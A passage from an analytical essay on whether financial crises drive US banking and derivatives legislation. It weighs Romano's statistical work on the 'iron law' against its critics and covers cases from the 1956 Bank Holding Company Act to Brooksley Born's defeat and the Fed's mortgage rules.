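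The merger also wasn't much of an outside shock. Mahon notes in *Financial Services Modernization Act of 1999 (Gramm-Leach-Bliley)* that the companies acted because they expected a change that Congress was already discussing, and Citigroup's own history calls the expected repeal crucial to the deal. Conti-Brown and his co-author call the merger's success random, though they acknowledge that the two chief executives chose their moment and may have sensed that the old rules were ready to fall. Still, twenty years of failed bills are decent evidence that Congress would have taken longer without the merger, which most likely brought repeal forward by some years without any bank having to fail.

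But Gramm-Leach-Bliley mostly loosened the rules, and the industry's largest firms were paying for the campaign. Mahon explains that a company wanting the new freedoms did have to keep its banks well capitalised and well managed, and accept the Fed as its overall supervisor. Firms could avoid these conditions by not applying, and most of the big Wall Street investment banks did not apply until the crisis.

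By contrast, an attempt to tighten regulation in the same period failed. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed reconsidering the exemption that left over-the-counter derivatives largely unregulated. The derivatives lobby, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Fed and the Securities and Exchange Commission opposed her, and she lost. Later that year Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, but even that didn't revive her proposal. An event that a small group of firms can use to get what they want may do little for people trying to restrain those firms.

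### The seven laws, sorted

The same problem shows up across the framework's other cases.

| Law | Main triggers, on the framework's account | Financial crisis beforehand? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Act, 1913 | Hearings on the "money trust" and the 1912 election, after a panic | Yes, the Panic of 1907 | Created a central bank |
| Banking Act, 1933 | Bank panics and the national bank holiday | Yes | Created federal deposit insurance and separated banks from securities firms |
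| Bank Holding Company Act, 1956 | The expansion of one large company, Transamerica | No | Restricted companies that own banks |
| Savings-and-loan reform, 1989 | The election of George H. W. Bush and his choice of priorities | Yes, hundreds of failed lenders | Closed insolvent lenders and raised capital requirements |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, 1999 | The Citicorp–Travelers merger | No | Let banks, insurers and securities firms combine |
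| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | The crisis of 2007–09 | Yes | Tightened regulation across most of finance |
| CARES Act, 2020 | The COVID-19 pandemic | No | Spent $2.2 trillion on economic relief |

Four of the seven laws followed a financial crisis. Of the other three, Gramm-Leach-Bliley loosened the rules and the CARES Act mostly paid out money, so only the 1956 act tightened regulation in calm times. Conti-Brown and his co-author picked the laws for variety, so the proportions don't mean much. But they also picked them partly to show how little crises matter, so it is telling that only one of them tightened regulation in calm times.

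Those who hold this view would object that a crisis explains less about 1913 and 1989 than the table suggests, and they have a point. Congress responded quickly to the Panic of 1907 by setting up a commission to study the matter. The Federal Reserve Act came six years after the panic, and its structure owed more to Woodrow Wilson's victory in 1912 than to the panic. The savings and loans, which took deposits and made home mortgages, had been in trouble for most of the 1980s. Closing the insolvent ones in 1985 would have cost about $15 billion, but Congress let them stay open. By the time Bush made the problem his first domestic priority in 1989, the bill for taxpayers was more than $160 billion.

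These cases show that a crisis can last for years without producing a law, and that elections often decide when one passes. They do not show that reform could have happened without the crisis. Bush, for example, is very unlikely to have asked Congress to close 350 savings and loans if they had been solvent.

Scholars disagree less about Dodd-Frank than one might expect. Conti-Brown and his co-author call it "quintessential crisis legislation" and say that, of the laws they studied, only the 1933 act comes as close to that description. They deny that the crisis determined its contents, such as the oversight council that Sheila Bair, who ran the federal deposit insurer, had campaigned for. Their position is compatible with thinking that nothing so strong would have passed without a crash. Roberta Romano, the Yale law professor whose account of financial lawmaking they set out to refute, argues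 in *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that crisis laws have a larger regulatory impact partly because the press and Congress are more attentive.

The framework is also very hard to prove wrong. If an election counts as a trigger, Congress is never more than two years from one. Anyone looking back from a law will find a suitable event, and the framework gives no estimate of how often similar events occurred without a law following.

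### The one that tightened the rules in a calm decade

The 1956 act is the best evidence that Congress can restrict large financial firms without a crisis. In the 1930s most American banks could not open branches in other states, but a holding company could get around this by buying a separate bank in each state. Transamerica, built by the California banker A. P. Giannini, did this more aggressively than anyone. It controlled Bank of America, which had nearly 500 branches, and banks in four other western states. It also controlled several insurers and, for a while, a salmon cannery.

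Officials had worries about Transamerica that would have sounded familiar in 2008. In a 1937 memo quoted in *Antimonopoly Banking After the New Deal* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta 2025), Leo Crowley, the head of the federal deposit insurer, warned that the failure of Bank of America would cost the insurance fund more than the simultaneous failure of the 4,000 smallest banks. Regulators refused to let Giannini's banks open new branches, but he bought existing ones instead. The Fed then brought an antitrust case and lost in court.

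President Roosevelt asked for legislation on bank holding companies in 1938. *That Which We Call a Bank* (Omarova and Tahyar, 2011) lists Senate bills from that year, 1941, 1945, 1947, 1949, 1953 and 1955. The law that finally passed made holding companies with more than one bank register with the Fed and give up most of their other businesses. It also barred them from buying a bank in another state unless that state's law expressly allowed it.

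No wave of bank failures pushed the bill through. The 1950s were an unusually quiet time in banking, and Conti-Brown and Vanatta find that the industry became less concentrated between the end of the war and 1960. Omarova and Tahyar give most of the credit to small independent banks, which wanted to keep large competitors out of their towns. These bankers were prominent throughout the country, and the Senate listened to them. They could also present their own interest as a defence of small business against monopoly, a cause many voters already supported.

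The side that wanted tighter rules had the concentrated interest. Olson's logic, which Coffee uses to explain why reform usually fails, therefore helps to explain why it passed in this case. The case disproves the claim that Congress never tightens financial regulation without a crash. It gives less support to the view that Dodd-Frank could have passed in a normal year, because households, who had the most to gain from that law, were far less organised than the small-town bankers.

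The 1956 act also took eighteen years to pass and was weaker than its supporters wanted. When Eisenhower signed it, he complained that its exemptions kept it from achieving its aims, and companies that owned a single bank were exempt until 1970. Crisis politics also played a part, since some of the original alarm about holding companies came from the collapse of two Detroit banking groups in 1933.

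If any of the post-2008 reforms could have passed this way, it was most likely those that applied only to the biggest firms, since small banks had something to gain from them. Designation is the obvious candidate, and it builds on the 1956 act. Omarova and Tahyar explain that Dodd-Frank extended the Fed's regime for bank holding companies, with some changes, to other firms that regulators designate. No comparable group of bankers would have supported the consumer bureau.

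### New regulators in Australia and Britain

Australia and Britain both rebuilt their regulatory agencies in the late 1990s. Opponents have fewer chances to block a government's bill in those countries than to block a president's in the United States, so these cases are better evidence of whether a government will want reform in calm times than of whether Congress would pass it.

In May 1996, Australia's treasurer announced an inquiry into the financial system, led by the businessman Stan Wallis. According to the Australian Treasury's *Financial System Inquiry*, its task was to review the previous fifteen or so years of deregulation and recommend how to regulate the system in future. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Submission to the Financial System Inquiry* (1996) named competition, globalisation and technology as the pressures on the system. The nearest thing to a trigger was the election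 of John Howard's government. Bushby (2013), in *Why financial services needs another Wallis Inquiry*, recalls that the inquiry was one of the first reviews the new government commissioned. Two state-owned banks had needed rescuing in 1990 and 1991, but these recent failures did not prompt the inquiry.

In 1998 the Australian government moved bank supervision from the central bank to a new authority that also supervised insurers and pension funds. This mostly changed who did the supervising. Much tougher rules for general insurers followed in 2001 and 2002, after the collapse of HIH, one of the country's largest insurers.

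Britain's change was quicker. On 20 May 1997, less than three weeks after Labour won the general election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that a single regulator, soon named the Financial Services Authority, would take over bank supervision from the Bank of England. Bank failures played a larger part in Britain than in Australia. Regulators had shut the fraud-ridden Bank of Credit and Commerce International in 1991, and one trader's losses had destroyed Barings in 1995. Both cases embarrassed the Bank of England and made it easier to argue that another body should supervise banks. But neither set off a general crisis, and two years had passed since Barings collapsed.

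The new authority did make some rules stricter. Investment firms, which had largely regulated themselves through industry bodies, now answered to a regulator with legal powers. Banks noticed less of a change, and their capital requirements still followed the Basel standards. The authority gained a reputation for light-touch regulation, but lost it, along with much of its credibility, when depositors ran on the mortgage lender Northern Rock in September 2007.

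In both countries, an election was enough to get the regulators reorganised. That adds some support to the idea that the United States could have created something like FSOC without a crash. But neither government tried to impose much higher capital requirements on large banks or anything like the Volcker Rule.

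## What the record of financial laws shows about crises

Britain, Australia and the seven American laws are hand-picked cases, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. A better test is to choose important laws by a fixed rule and check how many followed a crisis. Legal scholars have done this twice for the United States, with results that seem to conflict.

Before that, people mostly asserted the answer. Romano wrote in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that the enactment of major American financial regulation is "invariably crisis driven". Law & Liberty's *Why Dodd-Frank Is Already Failing* made a similar claim about "every major financial reform in U.S. history".

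Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, point out that nobody had used data to check the assumption that Congress passes major financial laws only when there is a crisis. They use citations to laws to identify the major ones, much as search engines rank a web page partly by how many other pages link to it. They find that major securities laws strongly fit the assumption, but that banking laws fit it far less well. They therefore advise people who want to change banking law not to wait for a crisis.

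Dodd-Frank contains both kinds of law. Its derivatives rules and hedge fund registration are close to securities regulation, while its resolution authority and tougher supervision of large banks are closer to banking law. If the historical pattern is a good guide, the derivatives rules would have been harder to pass than the banking provisions in a year without a crisis. Brooksley Born's defeat in 1998 also suggests this.

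### Twenty-five banking laws

Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, starts from a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) list of important banking laws. She keeps only the laws that deal specifically with banking, which leaves 25 passed between 1927 and 2010. She takes three American banking crises from economists' histories: the Great Depression (1929–33), the savings and loan crisis (1984–91) and the global financial crisis (2007–10). She calls a law a "crisis-driven statute" if Congress passed it during one of these crises or within two years of its end. Ten of the 25 laws meet this definition.

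| Period | Crisis window? | Important banking laws | Years in which Congress passed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927–28 | No | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 1929–35 | Yes, the Great Depression | 2 | 2 of 7 |
| 1936–83 | No | 7 | 6 of 48 |
| 1984–93 | Yes, the savings and loan crisis | 6 | 6 of 10 |
| 1994–2006 | No | 7 | 5 of 13 |
| 2007–10 | Yes, the global financial crisis | 2 | 2 of 4 |

Romano first applies a runs test, which checks whether events bunch together in time. She marks each year from 1927 to 2010 in which Congress passed a crisis-driven law, then counts the "runs", or unbroken stretches of marked or unmarked years. If the ten marked years were scattered at random, there would be about 19 runs on average. Bunching reduces the number, and there are about a dozen. Romano reports a z-statistic of −4.06, meaning that the number of runs is about four standard deviations below what chance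 would produce, which would hardly ever happen by luck. For the fifteen other laws the z-statistic is 0.65, well within the range of chance, so they show no pattern in time.

The definition guarantees some of this bunching, which makes the result less impressive. Crisis-driven laws can only fall inside three windows, which together cover 21 of the 84 years. Ten laws confined to those windows would tend to bunch even if Congress ignored crises.

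Romano's second test avoids this problem by pooling all 25 laws. It uses a logit model, a standard way to estimate how a condition changes the odds of an event, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Congress passed at least one important banking law in 12 of the 63 ordinary years (19%), so the odds were 12 to 51. In the crisis windows it did so in 10 of 21 years (48%), so the odds were 10 to 11. The odds in a crisis window were therefore about 3.9 times as high, and Romano's coefficient of 1.35 is the natural logarithm of that ratio. Multiplying the odds by 3.9 raises the chance by a smaller factor. For example, it would raise a yearly chance of 15% to about 41%.

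The estimate is rough, since Romano's standard error of 0.54 means the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 11. Six of the ten crisis-driven laws also come from the savings and loan crisis, so the evidence is closer to three independent observations than to 84.

The model also doesn't account for Congress legislating on banks more often in recent decades. Most of the years outside the crisis windows fall between 1936 and 1983, when it rarely did. From 1984 onwards, Congress passed an important banking law in 8 of 14 years inside the crisis windows (57%) and in 5 of 13 years outside them (38%). With so few years, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. It still seems likely that crises make banking laws more probable, but the effect may well be smaller than the headline figure.

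### Why the two studies disagree

Romano considers Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge's list of top banking laws unsuitable for testing her theory. Their methods differ in ways that could change the answer, including how they measure importance. Citation counts favour laws that people have to keep referring to. The FDIC's list reflects a regulator's retrospective judgement of which laws most affected banks. It includes the 2008 act that created TARP, and a law like that could matter enormously for a year or two without attracting many citations later.

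Any cutoff for "after a crisis" is also partly arbitrary. Romano gives sensible reasons for choosing two years: it leaves time for an election to change who is in control, it matches the length of a Congress, and Congress tends to pass more laws in its second session. A one-year cutoff would reclassify only two laws, those of 1935 and 1993, and would leave most of her results unchanged. Both laws continued agencies that earlier crisis laws had created, so counting them as crisis-driven seems fair.

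A five-year cutoff would make more difference. It would add two laws from 1994 and one from 1996 to the crisis-driven group, which would then outnumber the rest by 13 to 12. But the 1994 act on interstate banking and the 1996 act both relaxed rules, so adding them would support the claim that laws follow crises while weakening the claim that those laws are strict. The count also depends on when the savings and loan crisis began. High interest rates had already put many savings and loans in serious trouble when Congress loosened the rules for them in 1980 and 1982, so if the crisis is dated from 1980, both acts count as crisis-driven.

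The two studies also cover different laws. Romano studies only banking and excludes laws that apply to all businesses, such as Sarbanes-Oxley. She therefore leaves out the securities laws, where Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge find the strongest link with crises.

The two sides disagree, though, mainly because they are testing different claims. Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge test whether Congress passes major financial laws *only* when there is a crisis. By 2024 Romano was defending the claim that Congress passes them *whenever* there is a crisis, and that these laws increase regulation more than others do. Both could be right. Romano's own list supports Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge on banking, since 60% of the laws on it did not follow a crisis by her definition.

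### What the fifteen other laws were

Congress has passed fifteen important banking laws without a crisis, so it does not need one to pass such laws. Consistent with this, Romano writes in her 2024 paper that laws passed in ordinary times "certainly" do increase regulation.

However, many of the fifteen laws gave banks something they wanted. The 1980 act began to phase out limits on the interest that banks could pay depositors, the acts of 1994 and 1999 let banks expand into new states and new businesses, and a 2003 act let them exchange images of cheques instead of the paper originals. One of the two laws from 2006 has "Regulatory Relief" in its title. These laws are not evidence that Congress could have imposed Dodd-Frank on an unwilling industry without a crisis.

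A few of the other laws on the list are more relevant. They include the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 and a 1966 act that gave the federal banking agencies stronger enforcement powers. In 1978 Congress limited the loans that banks could make to their own insiders, and in a separate act it brought the American branches of foreign banks under federal regulation. So Congress has tightened banking rules in calm times more than once, though all of these laws were far narrower than Dodd-Frank.

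Laws from outside Romano's period also had triggers other than a financial crisis. *Why Financial Crises Recur* (Gorton and Zhang, 2025) describes how Congress set up a system of national banks in 1863 to help pay for the Civil War, and accidentally made banks safer for a while. It also discusses the GENIUS Act of 2025, which regulates stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value. Congress passed that law without a general financial crisis, but much of the cryptocurrency industry wanted it, so it resembles Gramm-Leach-Bliley more than Dodd-Frank.

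### How much stricter the crisis laws were

Romano measures the strictness of the laws by counting words that usually impose a duty or a ban: "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". The crisis-driven laws contain 1,220 of these on average, and the others 339. She measures complexity by counting conditional words such as "if", "except" and "unless", which average 612 in the crisis-driven laws and 218 in the others. Laws have grown longer over time, but after allowing for the year of enactment, a crisis-driven law still has about 860 more restrictive words.

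The rules agencies wrote after these laws show a similar gap. Romano counted the same restrictive words in the federal code of banking regulations, leaving out laws passed too close together to tell their effects apart. In the year after a crisis-driven law, the number of these words grew by 17% on average, compared with 3% after other laws. Over two years, the increases were 26% after crisis-driven laws and 10% after others.

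This is the best statistical evidence that reform as strong as Dodd-Frank needed a crisis, and it points in the direction Coffee would expect, but it is not very solid. Dodd-Frank is one of the ten crisis-driven laws and is exceptionally long, so it probably accounts for a good part of the difference in averages. The comparison of later regulations uses only six crisis-driven laws for the first year and five for two years. The result also depends on how one measures growth. Romano finds a statistically significant difference in the percentage increase but not in the average number of words added. In a separate regression, she finds a significant result for words added but not for percentages. She acknowledges that she cannot fully explain this.

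Word counts are also a questionable measure of strictness, because a law that says an agency "shall repeal" a rule counts as more regulation. The economist Francesco Trebbi makes this objection in *Discussion of “Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?”* (2024). Trebbi and two colleagues had built another index, based on what firms spend on compliance staff. They compared it with a word-based index for the oil and gas industry, which Congress deregulated in 2005 and the government regulated more tightly after the 2010 BP oil spill. Trebbi concluded that the word counts could not be used to distinguish deregulation from regulation. Romano replies that the two kinds of index are positively correlated overall, and that the spending data do not go back far enough to cover the Depression.

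Trebbi points to an index that instead tracks four specific banking policies: limits on branches, the separation of commercial from investment banking, ceilings on interest rates, and the separation of banking from insurance. Congress had loosened all four by the end of 1999. Yet Romano's word count dipped only briefly in the late 1990s and passed its previous peak within three years of the low point. The count may be a fair measure of how much paperwork banks face, but it misses some of the largest changes in what they are allowed to do.

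Trebbi also questions the choice of crises. If currency and inflation crises count as well, there were twelve episodes between 1915 and 2016, covering 32 of the 102 years. With crises that frequent, it is hard to say which one a law responded to. Trebbi concludes that the evidence "moves in the right direction" but is not conclusive, which seems about right.

### Tighter rules without new laws

Agencies can tighten regulation without new laws from Congress. Romano compares how fast restrictive words accumulated in the banking code in different periods. Their number grew by about 12% a year from 1929 to 1937 and about 11% a year from 2007 to 2012. But it also grew by about 10% a year from 1961 to 1976, when there was no banking crisis and Congress passed only one important banking law. In that period, agencies were using powers they already had, and the whole federal government was writing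 more rules.

Romano argues that crises still mattered more after allowing for the general upward trend. Her argument depends heavily on the shape of that trend. Her main model uses a straight line, but the word count rose from 363 at the start of the Depression to more than 29,000 in 2007, with most of the increase after 1960. A straight line fitted to such a curve is too high in the middle and too low near the ends, where the Depression and the 2008 crisis fall. When Romano allows the trend to curve, the effects of the 2008 crisis and the savings and loan crisis remain statistically significant, but the effect of the Depression does not.

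The record from 1961 to 1976 gives some support to the view that parts of the post-2008 package could have come sooner. Regulators didn't need sixty Senate votes where they already had legal authority, as they did over bank capital. But they could not have created a consumer bureau or a resolution authority without legislation.

### The weak effect of the savings and loan crisis

The savings and loan crisis suggests that more bank failures do not necessarily lead to stricter regulation. More than 2,000 institutions failed, compared with fewer than 500 in the global financial crisis. Congress passed six important banking laws, more than in the other two crises combined, but restrictive words in the banking code grew by only 2.4% a year from 1984 to 1995, about a fifth of the rate in the other two crises.

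Romano considers several explanations and finds none fully satisfying. The failures were concentrated in Texas, the rest of the Southwest and the Northeast. There was no stock market crash on the scale of those in the other two crises, and the recession lasted only eight months, compared with 18 months after 2007 and 43 in the Depression. Most people outside the affected regions probably felt little effect. This would fit Coffee's account, in which public anger matters rather than the number of bank failures. But Congress passed so many laws in response that it clearly treated the crisis as a national problem.

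Politics may explain more. The first five of the six laws passed under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, whereas Democrats controlled both branches when the Depression-era laws and Dodd-Frank passed. Democratic control alone doesn't seem to be enough, because most of Romano's measures of regulation fell during two calmer periods of Democratic control, 1950–52 and 1994–95. She suggests that the response is strongest when a crisis and Democratic control coincide, which is close to Coffee's later view. The pattern fits all three crises, but three cases provide little basis for separating the effect of politics from that of the recession's severity.

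The savings and loan case counts against a simple version of the crisis view, in which any serious banking crisis gives reformers what they want. It also suggests that a milder crisis in 2008 might have led to several laws, but none as strict as Dodd-Frank.

### Evidence from other countries

Research on many countries can draw on far more than three crises, but in most of it "reform" means liberalisation, the removal of government controls. Dodd-Frank did nearly the opposite. Economists in this field have often asked whether a crisis helps a government open up its economy over the objections of protected industries.

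Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021), in *Policies in Hard Times*, tested that idea on 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. Their data include 306 crises, 107 of them banking crises and the rest inflation or debt crises. They scored each country's policies from 0 to 1 in seven areas, with higher scores for more market-oriented policy. They then compared how scores changed in the five years from the start of a crisis with how they changed in countries that were not in such a period at the time.

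Crises did not speed up liberalisation in any of the seven areas. In banking, the average score fell by 0.036, or 8% of its mean. Most of the fall came from autocracies, where the score dropped 17%, while the change in democracies was too small to distinguish from zero. The overall fall disappears when Gokmen and colleagues look at banking crises alone.

These results leave open whether crises lead to tighter financial rules. The banking score rises when a government removes interest-rate ceilings or sells state-owned banks, but also when it makes bank supervisors more independent or adopts the Basel capital standards. A country that responded to a crisis by bringing back controls on lending and raising capital requirements could therefore end up with the same score as before. The data also end two years before Lehman failed. The study is good evidence against the idea that a crisis helps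 to pass every kind of reform, but it provides little evidence about the kind that followed 2008.

In *Resolving Debt Overhang*, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013) found that the governing coalition's share of the vote was more than 6 percentage points lower in the five years after a banking crisis than before it, when it averaged 56%. The opposition's share was 8 points higher. This was true whether or not the government had been in power when the crisis began. They expected weaker governments to pass fewer financial reforms, but called their evidence on that point "less clear-cut". Here too, the data on reform mainly measure liberalisation.

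The United States didn't follow this pattern at first, since the 2008 election gave the new president larger majorities in Congress. But the Republicans won the House in November 2010, less than four months after Obama signed Dodd-Frank, and gridlock followed, which Mian and colleagues regard as normal after a crisis. The law's timing therefore looks fortunate. A crisis makes people want reform, but it also tends to weaken the governments that would have to pass it, so a reform that isn't finished quickly may not get finished at all.

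Jihad Dagher's *Regulatory Cycles* (2018) is the most relevant study here because it covers how strict financial regulation is, not only liberalisation. Gokmen and colleagues summarise its ten case studies of major crises that followed a boom in lending or share prices. Dagher finds that governments tended to loosen regulation in the boom and tighten it after the crash. Because every case includes a crisis, the study can't show how often governments tighten rules without one. But it suggests that the boom years just before 2007 were an especially bad time to propose something like Dodd-Frank, and that failure to pass reforms then is weaker evidence of what Congress might have passed in a more ordinary decade.

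## American proposals that stalled before 2008

Reformers had proposed many of Dodd-Frank's main ideas years before the crash, though Congress may have needed the crisis to pass them. Proposals on derivatives, mortgages and consumer credit, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac all stalled before September 2008, but some came much closer to passing than others. Other parts of the law were newer. For example, Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson published a blueprint for reorganising the regulators only in March 2008, and that summer he asked for authority to wind down failing non-bank firms.

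### The first attempts to regulate derivatives

Until the early 1990s, American law required most derivatives to trade on exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In January 1993 the CFTC exempted many privately negotiated contracts. Procter & Gamble lost more than $100 million on derivatives in early 1994, and Orange County in California went bankrupt that December after its treasurer's bets on interest rates lost money.

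In *Financial Derivatives* (1994), the General Accounting Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, urged lawmakers to put every major dealer in over-the-counter derivatives under federal safety-and-soundness regulation. Banks already had such a regulator, but the affiliates that securities firms and insurers used to deal in derivatives did not. Banks and brokerages replied that the changes would harm the American economy, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Report Warns of Risk in Derivatives* (1994).

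Members of Congress introduced several bills, none of which became law. One of them, H.R. 4503, came from Henry Gonzalez, the Democrat who chaired the House Banking Committee, and Jim Leach, its senior Republican. GAO told Congress that June that the bill would make regulators set consistent standards for capital, accounting, disclosure and examinations.

The industry headed off these proposals partly by offering to regulate itself. In March 1995 the six largest securities dealers published a voluntary framework for estimating their risks with their own models and sharing the results with regulators. GAO eventually closed its main recommendation as not implemented, explaining that this voluntary action, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", had replaced the urgency for Congress to act. This explanation is unusually direct support for the view that reform needed a crisis, but it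 is only one official's note on why a recommendation lapsed.

### Brooksley Born's questions

Brooksley Born became chair of the CFTC in 1996 and returned to the subject two years later. By mid-1997 the most common over-the-counter contracts had a notional value of $28.7 trillion, about two and a half times as much as at the end of 1994. (The notional value is the sum used to calculate payments. It is far larger than what the parties stand to lose, and the market value of the contracts was only about 3% of it.)

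On 7 May 1998 the CFTC issued a "concept release", a document that asks for comments before an agency decides whether to propose rules. The release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), asked whether to change the 1993 exemptions and invited evidence for loosening them as well as tightening them. Its questions covered clearing, trading facilities, registration, capital, internal controls, sales practices, record-keeping and reporting.

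Other regulators had tried to stop the release. According to handwritten notes of a meeting that April, described in the Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the financial community was "petrified". Rubin warned that the Treasury would publicly deny the CFTC's jurisdiction if Born went ahead. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, worried that the business would move to London. On the day of the release, Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), announced their "grave concerns" in *Joint Statement* (1998) and said they were prepared to seek legislation.

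Born's critics mainly argued that her questions would create legal uncertainty by encouraging claims that swaps, a common type of over-the-counter derivative, were really futures contracts. Federal law generally made futures contracts illegal unless they traded on an approved exchange. If a court accepted such a claim, the side losing money on the swap might be able to refuse to pay.

The worry had some basis, but the CFTC had tried to deal with it. In its release, the agency kept every existing exemption in force and promised that any new restriction would apply only to later contracts. Congress could also have made the contracts enforceable and regulated the dealers at the same time. Inside the White House, the economic adviser Sarah Rosen thought the Treasury's case was weak, and wrote in an email that it "sounds like Treasury wants to protect the traders from regulation".

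Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt then asked Congress to bar the CFTC from making rules while a committee of senior regulators, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, studied the matter. In July, Born (1998) told the House Banking Committee in *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* that the resulting bill would stop the CFTC from acting even in an emergency, and an emergency occurred two months later.

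### Why Long-Term Capital Management did not lead to regulation

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. Its partners included two Nobel laureates. At the end of 1997 it had $4.7 billion of its partners' capital and $129 billion in investments, according to figures Leach gave at a hearing (House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, *Hedge Fund Operations*, 1998).

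The fund bet that gaps between the prices of different bonds would return to their usual size. When Russia defaulted in August 1998, the gaps widened instead. LTCM lost almost $2 billion that month, about half its capital, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hedge Funds*. It also held derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion, so it was hard to judge how far the losses would spread if it failed. In late September the New York Fed persuaded more than a dozen banks and securities firms to put in about $3.6 billion and take over the fund.

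LTCM's near-failure was sudden and rare, and it revealed a serious possible harm that seemed to prove Born right. It also reached the agenda, with congressional hearings within days. Yet in October, a few weeks after the rescue, Congress passed a six-month moratorium that stopped Born's CFTC from acting.

One reason is that only Born's opponents had a proposal ready. The regulators opposing her had drafted a moratorium by June, and Congress could add it to a spending law that it needed to pass anyway. Born had only published questions and would have needed months to turn the answers into rules. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window had opened, but the only proposal ready for it was for less regulation.

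LTCM's troubles also had several possible explanations. At the hearing on 1 October, Leach, who had sponsored a derivatives bill four years earlier, agreed with Born that the troubles were a "wake-up call" about derivatives. But he thought her policy would increase the risks by making contracts less certain. He also blamed the banks, which had lent to a fund that wouldn't show them its positions. Other members asked about limits on borrowing and whether the Fed should have arranged a rescue.

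The officials who had opposed Born in May also ran the government's inquiry into what had gone wrong. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) treated excessive leverage, meaning too much borrowing relative to capital, as the main problem. The group called for more disclosure by hedge funds, better risk management by their lenders, and more power for regulators to get information about the unregulated affiliates of securities and futures firms. It did not recommend regulating hedge funds directly, partly because the group feared driving them offshore, as American Banker's *Clinton Panel* reported. Born also signed the report.

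While the group was drafting it, the White House economist Douglas Elmendorf suggested stressing that financial innovation had outrun the rules. He called this a "convenient argument" because it "absolves us of regulating badly in the past". This was one adviser's memo, but it points to a general difficulty, since the officials who have to propose reform after a near miss are often the ones who would have to admit a mistake.

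The most important reason was probably that the LTCM rescue worked. Private firms paid for it, taxpayers lost nothing, and markets recovered within months. In Coffee's account, reform depends on public anger, and people had little to be angry about after LTCM. Rubin later told the official inquiry into the 2008 crisis that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the industry's opposition was insurmountable. He may be right about the industry, but he understates his own role, since he led the effort to stop Born.

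Even modest measures failed unless the industry wanted them. In September 1999 Richard Baker, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee, introduced a bill to make the largest hedge funds report their total assets, leverage and other risk data every quarter. American Banker's *Call for Hedge Fund Disclosures Is Expected* put the threshold at $3 billion of capital, $20 billion of assets or leverage of more than ten to one. ProPublica's *H.R.2924* (1999) dates the bill's last major action to March 2000. The Working Group had also asked Congress to protect derivatives dealers when a trading partner goes bankrupt by letting them settle all their contracts with that partner as one net sum. Dealers wanted that change, and Congress made it in 2005.

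### From the 2000 Act to Dodd-Frank

Born left the CFTC in June 1999. That November the Working Group, which included her successor, unanimously recommended changes to create legal certainty for over-the-counter derivatives, according to the Treasury Department's *President's Working Group on Financial Markets Releases Over-the-Counter Derivatives Report*. Congress broadly followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. The act took most contracts between large, sophisticated parties out of the CFTC's reach and stopped states from applying their gambling laws to them. Born (2011) notes in *Deregulation* that the notional value of the market then grew more than sevenfold, to $672.6 trillion in June 2008.

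Regulators made one serious attempt to tighten the rules on hedge funds in calm times. In October 2004 the SEC voted 3–2 to require hedge fund managers to register and allow inspections of their records. It acted under an existing law, so it did not need Congress's approval. The rule took effect in February 2006, but a federal appeals court struck it down that June because it did not fit the wording of the law. In 2007 the Working Group again decided against asking for legislation.

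Congress also slightly tightened derivatives regulation before Lehman failed. The 2008 farm bill gave the CFTC more authority over electronic trading in energy contracts, which the 2000 act had largely exempted. The main causes were the Enron scandal, the 2006 collapse of a hedge fund that traded natural gas, and high fuel prices. Supporters had needed about six years to get the change passed, and it did not affect most financial derivatives.

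The same proposals advanced quickly after September 2008. AIG had sold credit default swaps, which work much like insurance against a borrower's default, on $79 billion of risky mortgage securities. It had not set aside capital to cover the losses, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescue it. Dodd-Frank then introduced rules on most of the subjects in Born's concept release, including clearing, trading facilities, registration, capital and reporting. Gary Gensler, who had supported the 2000 act as a Treasury official, pressed for the new rules as chair of the CFTC.

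Hedge fund managers also had to register, although few people considered their funds a main cause of the crisis. The crash evidently helped to pass some rules even though it provided little direct evidence that they were needed.

### Mortgage rules at the Federal Reserve

The Fed could have restricted risky mortgages without a new law. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 let it ban unfair or deceptive mortgage practices by any lender, including nonbanks. The act also put special limits on loans with very high interest rates or fees.

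Edward Gramlich, a member of the Fed's board, was well placed to press for using these powers. In *Predatory lending practices*, Gramlich (2000) warned a House committee about excessive fees, fraud and "loan flipping", in which a lender repeatedly refinances a borrower's loan to collect fees. Around the same time, he privately suggested to Greenspan that Fed examiners inspect the consumer lending companies that banks owned. Greenspan opposed this, and Gramlich did not take it to the full board.

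In December 2001 the Fed extended the limits on high-cost loans. It expected them to cover 26% of subprime loans, up from 9%, and Gramlich presented this as a way to deal with abuses without choking off the market, according to National Mortgage News' *Gramlich Explains Fed HOEPA Move*. The limits covered far fewer loans than expected, because lenders could set their rates and fees just below the thresholds. The Fed did not generally require lenders to check whether borrowers could repay.

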